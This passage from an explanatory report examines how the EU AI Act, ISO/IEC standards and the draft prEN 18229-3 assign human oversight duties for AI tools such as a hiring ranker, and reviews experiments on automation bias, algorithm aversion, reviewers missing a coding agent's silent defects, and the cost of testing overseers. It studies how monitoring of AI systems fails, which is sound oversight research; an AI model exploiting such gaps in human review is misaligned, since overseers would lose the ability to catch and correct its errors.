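In Principle rejects this reading, mainly because the vendor would then have to make oversight possible but nobody would have to carry it out, which would defeat the purpose of the rules. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, so an employer that must follow the instructions must also apply those measures. On this view, the employer may decide only how to apply them. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe how they implement oversight, which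 makes sense only if oversight is already a duty.

This interpretation is more convincing than the literal one, but it works only if the vendor's instructions include oversight measures. If they include none, the employer's duty depends on a badly worded sentence about assigning staff. An employer would be unwise to rely on that gap to avoid oversight. VDE treats the deployer's duties as settled and includes among them suspending use when risks or malfunctions arise.

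The employer can't delegate the whole task to software either. *In Principle* accepts that machines may help overseers, for instance by selecting relevant information, but not that they may replace human awareness of what the system is doing. TS 8200, the specification on controllability, is broader because it allows a controller to be another machine. A program that reviewed and corrected every ranking might make the hiring tool controllable, but it would not meet the Act's requirement for oversight by natural persons.

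If a system presents a risk and does not comply with the Act, national authorities can order its withdrawal from the market. People who use an AI system for purely personal purposes have no duty to oversee it.

### The European draft and the new dates

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses on the Act's own list, including recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as machinery.

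European standards bodies are writing a standard to support Article 14. If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can have its system presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may comply in another way, but must then show that its system meets those requirements.

The draft, prEN 18229-3, provides "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for human oversight in any sector, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*. Its scope includes requirements, unlike that of ISO/IEC 42105. It is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which describes the vendor much better than an employer that buys a finished tool.

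In February 2026, VDE described EN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The planned topics included the link with risk management, technical measures in the system, measures for deployers, remote biometric identification, and the information instructions should contain. By 30 July, when BSI published the British draft for comment, human oversight had become a separate Part 3.

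The catalogue entries do not explain the change. A separate part can go through comments and voting at its own pace, so a dispute about human oversight need not delay the rules on logging. A company can also cite a separate part more easily in a contract. It is unclear whether either advantage motivated the committee.

### The hiring tool under each document

The documents differ both in what they ask of the two companies and in how far they bind them.

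| Document | Vendor | Employer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Consider human control and monitoring from design onwards | Consider human control and monitoring while using the tool | Guidance, not yet final |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | The board should accept responsibility for the company's use of AI | The board should set limits on the tool's use and ensure adequate oversight | Guidance |
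| ISO/IEC 42001 | Must assess effects on applicants; should consider oversight in design and tell users how to override the ranking | Must assess effects on applicants and ensure staff competence; should consider giving reviewers authority to override | Requirements for a certificate, but only guidance on oversight itself |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assess and document how the tool could affect applicants | Do the same for its own use of the tool | Guidance |
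| EU AI Act | Must make effective oversight possible and describe the measures in the instructions | Must follow the instructions and assign competent, trained people with authority and support | Law, from 2 December 2027 for this tool |
| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Meet the standard's requirements on human oversight | Not the primary audience | Voluntary, not yet final |

Suppose the recruiter invites the top 15 applicants every time and never opens another application. A board that tolerated this would be ignoring the advice in ISO/IEC 38507, but it would not be breaching a requirement. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could object if the employer's own plan called for checking a sample of the other applications, or if the vendor's instructions did and the employer had adopted the control on intended use. Otherwise the employer might keep its certificate, provided it had assessed the risk and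 treated it in another way.

The employer would break the AI Act if the instructions required it to read a sample. If they did not mention this, whether it broke the law would depend on the disputed reading of Article 26. The vendor could also be at fault. If the tool showed only the top 15, the recruiter could not reverse the decision about anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with Article 14.

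This does little to help the applicant ranked 212th directly. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control under which people can report a system's adverse effects, but she could use it only if she knew that the employer had ranked her with software and suspected that the ranking was wrong.

### Whether the international standards are specific enough

People who work on compliance disagree about how much the international standards can help organisations comply with the Act. The catalogue entry for the European version of ISO/IEC 42001 presents the standard as a way to maintain "ethical oversight and regulatory compliance". *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the standard as "light on detail" and not prescriptive.

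IAPP's description is accurate, and the lack of detail is partly deliberate. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 says that the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes so that organisations can combine it with other frameworks. The standard is also meant for organisations of any size and type. A rule that suited a hospital with a thousand AI users would be excessive for a shop that uses one tool to hire two people a year.

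A larger difficulty is that ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers the employer's management system, whereas Article 14 sets requirements for the hiring tool itself. An employer could have excellent policies and trained staff but still buy a tool that conceals most applicants. The European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not change this, because a European standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the Commission cites it for that purpose.

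ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as the risks to the company. Its weakness is that managers decide which risks are acceptable, whereas the Act sets a minimum that they cannot waive.

ISO/IEC 42105 is more closely related to Article 14 because it is entirely about human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* lists both ISO/IEC 42105 and the European trustworthiness framework among the documents meant to guide compliance testing. An international guide could help a vendor find suitable measures, but if it contains only recommendations, it can't settle whether the vendor has done enough.

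The Act is not very specific either. It requires oversight to be "commensurate" with the risks and "appropriate and proportionate", but a vendor cannot work out from these phrases how many applications a recruiter should read. European standards writers have to turn them into verifiable requirements for every sector at once, so they can hardly fix a sample of 20 for hiring tools, medical scanners and border checks alike. It would be more realistic to require each provider to state a figure for its own system and show, with test results, why it is high enough.

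## Whether human overseers can do what the standards assume

A recruiter with training, authority and a well-designed screen would meet most of what the AI Act and the ISO/IEC documents ask of a human overseer. It does not follow that she makes the hiring tool's results any better. A duty of oversight makes sense only on four assumptions about the overseer, which the documents mostly leave unstated:

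- she notices when an output is wrong;
- she understands the output well enough to judge it;
- she has the time and authority to act;
- the result is better after she steps in.

Earlier reviews were pessimistic. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes this passage with approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that overseers can miss wrong outputs or intervene badly. Later experiments are more mixed and give a better idea of when each assumption fails.

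### Noticing errors

A mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience didn't remove the bias. The suggestions were simulated, and a real tool that was wrong so often would probably lose its users' trust, so the effect may differ in size in a clinic.

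Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. One group saw advice without errors, and the other saw advice to which the researchers had added clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

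Some of the evidence for automation bias may overstate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that suited them. People who are paid by the task have little reason to check a recommendation carefully, so the experiments with online workers partly measure a lack of incentive.

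Experts can also oversee a real system well. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, they usually identified the hallucinations, and doctor and model together produced fewer errors overall. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed, but the trial is good evidence that oversight can work when a specialist checks claims against a patient's own test results.

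How well people can oversee AI agents depends heavily on whether a mistake produces a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that made the checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

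This is a problem for the taxi company whose engineer approves changes to the payment code. Because the agent tests its own work first, the defects that reach the engineer are mostly silent ones. The engineer's confidence is also not a reliable sign that the code is sound. Ghanem cites an earlier controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

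### Understanding outputs

Developers often try to help overseers by explaining a system's outputs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent rationale can make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

Explaining a system's general faults may work better than justifying each output. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants who received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm were more likely to identify the bias than those who did not. An overseer who identifies a bias still has to decide which outputs it has affected and by how much.

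### Time, effort and authority

In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, as The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* recounts. Even the fastest drivers in the takeover studies needed about ten times as long. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop paying attention. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, so an overseer who monitors a system for a whole shift can still miss the few seconds when they need to act.

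In an office, the problem is more often the effort it takes to disagree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Many forms let the user accept a suggestion with one click but require a written justification to reject it. The benefits caseworker with 72 seconds per claim has a strong reason to accept, especially with a productivity target to meet.

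Formal authority may not be enough if overseers are reluctant to use it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case, they found a risk that the two people formally in charge of oversight would feel less responsible because each could assume the other was checking.

### Whether stepping in improves the result

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight of discriminatory AI on 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe how it worked:

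1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of work performance, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money.
2. The researchers trained models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models did not.
3. That summer, each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of the models. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

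The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it graded each characteristic. Participants were still as likely to follow it as they were to follow the fair AI. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

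Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good. Participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the gap in grades was wide, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Those who had its help earned no more than those who worked alone. Even if people ignore most of an AI's useful advice, it can still shift the balance between men and women, because a weak influence on each choice adds up if it is always in the same direction.

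Other studies also find people rejecting good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public made an identification before an AI system advised them. They switched from a correct answer to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they discounted correct advice significantly more often than that. Walter reports that American judges commonly overrule algorithmic recommendations in ways that harm defendants. A 2022 study by Stevenson and Doleac found that if the judges had followed the algorithm, incarceration rates would have been considerably lower with no loss to public safety.

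These results may differ from those of the mammography study partly because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion while reading the image. Designers who try to reduce automation bias may therefore increase algorithm aversion, and the net effect depends on how often the system is right.

### A signal-detection example

Suppose that an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer checks all of them, corrects 60% of the errors (12) and wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 correct decisions (49):

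20 − 12 + 49 = 57 errors

The review has almost tripled the number of errors, although the reviewer is far from incompetent. She is 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. But there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so she would have to be more than 49 times as likely for the review to reduce errors. In general, review helps only if

share of errors corrected ÷ share of correct outputs overturned > number of correct outputs ÷ number of errors

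If she corrects 60% of the errors, she will add more errors than she removes once she overturns more than 1.2% of the correct decisions. Even if she caught every error, the limit would be about 2%.

| Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 20 |
| 60% | 5% | 57 |
| 100% | 5% | 49 |
| 60% | 1% | 18 |
| 90% | 1% | 12 |

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for such results. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily she overturns an output when in doubt. A manager can change the reviewer's response bias by telling her to intervene only when she is sure, but this helps little. In the standard model, with normally distributed evidence of equal spread,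 she would do best at the same sensitivity by overturning about four decisions in 1,000. That would leave roughly 19 errors instead of 20, after she had read all 1,000 files. A larger improvement requires greater sensitivity, which means better information or more skill.

It also becomes harder for human review to reduce errors as AI improves. If the system made only 2 errors in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer would need to be 499 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one to fix as many errors as they introduced.

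However, some errors are more serious than others. If a missed tumour is more than about four times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up scan, correcting 12 missed tumours outweighs ordering 49 unnecessary scans. An organisation can also have the reviewer check fewer cases. Suppose the software flags 100 uncertain decisions, which include 15 of the 20 errors. With the same accuracy as before, the reviewer corrects 9 of those errors and wrongly overturns about 4 of the 85 correct decisions, reducing the total from 20 errors to 15. Her interventions now help because errors are more common among the cases she sees.

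### Training, interfaces and caseloads

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people get better at catching a system's errors if they encounter some during training. Such training differs from a general course on AI like the one the Pakistani doctors had taken. It is also the opposite of what happened in the mammography study, where radiologists learned from ten correct suggestions in a row that they could relax. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early experience with a system strongly affects how people use it later, so a hospital might do well to show radiologists known mistakes during their first week with a new tool.

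An interface can hide the AI's answer until the overseer has recorded her own. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think through a case first seems to somewhat reduce the influence of the AI's answer, though people like such systems less. It also takes longer, because the overseer has to do the whole task rather than check the AI's work.

A design that takes less of the reviewer's time has the system propose a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this made joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Like the 100 flagged decisions, this design uses the reviewer's time on cases where the machine is uncertain, so no one reviews a wrong answer that the machine is confident in.

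The evidence for lighter caseloads is more indirect. People correct less when correcting takes effort, and an interviewee in the preliminary study by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to accepting lower quality when in a rush. This suggests that more time would help, but time alone would not have helped the participants who ran the wrong checks. An engineer with a whole morning to check a payment change still needs to know which test would expose a silent defect.

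### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues consider oversight effective if it reduces risk. They argue that an overseer achieves this if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The table compares these four conditions with the documents from earlier sections.

| Condition | What it requires | Closest provisions | What they leave open |
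|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would really avert the risk | Control points in TS 8200; override and stop in Article 14 and OECD principle 1.4(b) | TS 8200 and the OECD wording do not require a person |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system, the risk and the possible remedies | State information in TS 8200; understanding and interpretation in Article 14; training and user information in ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 14 covers outputs but does not mention inputs |
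| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive, decide freely and carry out the decision | Awareness of automation bias in Article 14; resources in ISO/IEC 42001 | Time per case and length of shift |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | No direct equivalent | Conflicts between oversight and the overseer's other duties |

The documents address overseers' causal power better than their intentions. The law deals mainly with what people do, so it can hardly require a recruiter to care, but her employer can avoid giving her reasons not to. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must both guard against unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, participants saw themselves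 as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

Making overseers accountable can also backfire. A recruiter who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system's ranking may let a doubtful one stand to avoid explaining herself. An employer could reduce this problem by asking her to justify a sample of her acceptances as well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and theories of job design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have intentions that fit their role.

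These four conditions help explain why oversight fails. The reviewer who turned 20 errors into 57 had the power to overturn decisions, and she may have been attentive and well-meaning, so she lacked epistemic access. But the definitions rely on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. Still, nobody could have discovered the reviewer's problem from the definitions without counting her mistakes.

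### Testing compliance by checklist or experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* places possible compliance tests between two extremes. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. At the other, researchers observe overseers at work and measure how often they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

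A checklist costs little and gives every company the same questions, but an overseer can pass it and still fail at the job. The doctors in Pakistan, for example, would have passed an item on AI training. Adding more specific items doesn't solve this, because the list could grow indefinitely and each item would still record a precaution rather than how well the overseer does the job.

An experiment measures the result but takes much more work. A tester needs about 90 errors to estimate, within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, what share of them a reviewer corrects. If the system errs in 2% of cases, it would take about 4,500 ordinary cases to produce that many errors. The tester also needs about 250 correct cases, none of which the reviewer overturns, to show with the same confidence that the reviewer overturns no more than 1.2% of correct outputs. At five minutes each, those 250 cases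 would take each reviewer nearly 21 hours. The company might also have to repeat the test whenever the system or the staff changes, and a small business could hardly afford it.

Testers can save time by planting errors, but this makes the test less realistic. Reviewers who see an error in every fifth case are likely to be more alert than those who see one in every fifty. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the system's own errors. Ghanem warns that this can happen when a reviewer shares the system's blind spots.

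Some requirements have no agreed right answer against which to judge the overseer's decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that selects three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which may count as unfair under the standard set by the tool's provider, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who accepts the list may be trusting the tool too much, or may have sensibly judged the difference too small to matter. An auditor cannot show that automation bias influenced the recruiter without first settling what the right decision was.

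*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests combining the methods, with an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. It might be better to choose the method according to the stakes, since a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. A shop that hires two people a year can't spread the cost of a proper trial the way the provider of a cancer-detection tool sold to hundreds of hospitals can. But the provider of the shop's system could test the typical overseer and publish the rates, and the shop would then only have to check that its own conditions were similar.

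### Accountability and dignity

Defenders of human oversight can reply that error counts measure only part of its value. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, includes accountability and empathy among the dimensions of fairness that oversight can serve. A benefits claimant may reasonably want a person to take responsibility for refusing her, listen to her and recognise what the refusal means for her family, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Ghanem argues that machines cannot take over three human functions: deciding what a system ought to do, answering for it, and stopping it as a last resort. A person can perform these functions without checking every output.

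Accountability is a good reason to keep people involved, but a weak defence of a reviewer who has no real influence. Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to the machine takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Overseers seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and a drone crash. Accountability therefore depends on much the same conditions as accuracy. Sterz and colleagues make this link explicit by treating causal power, epistemic access and self-control as conditions for moral responsibility too.

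Requiring a person to review every case for the sake of dignity can also increase errors. In the signal-detection example, review causes 37 additional wrong decisions, and the people affected might not feel that they were treated with more respect. A benefits office could instead let the software's routine decisions stand and have its caseworkers hear appeals. Claimants often know when a figure is wrong, so errors should be more common among appeals than among decisions in general, and the same caseworker would do more good there. The office would also need somebody to look for patterns across all decisions, on behalf of claimants who never find out that they have grounds to appeal. Green's proposal to move from human oversight to institutional oversight supports a similar approach, since it makes the institution responsible for showing that the whole arrangement works.
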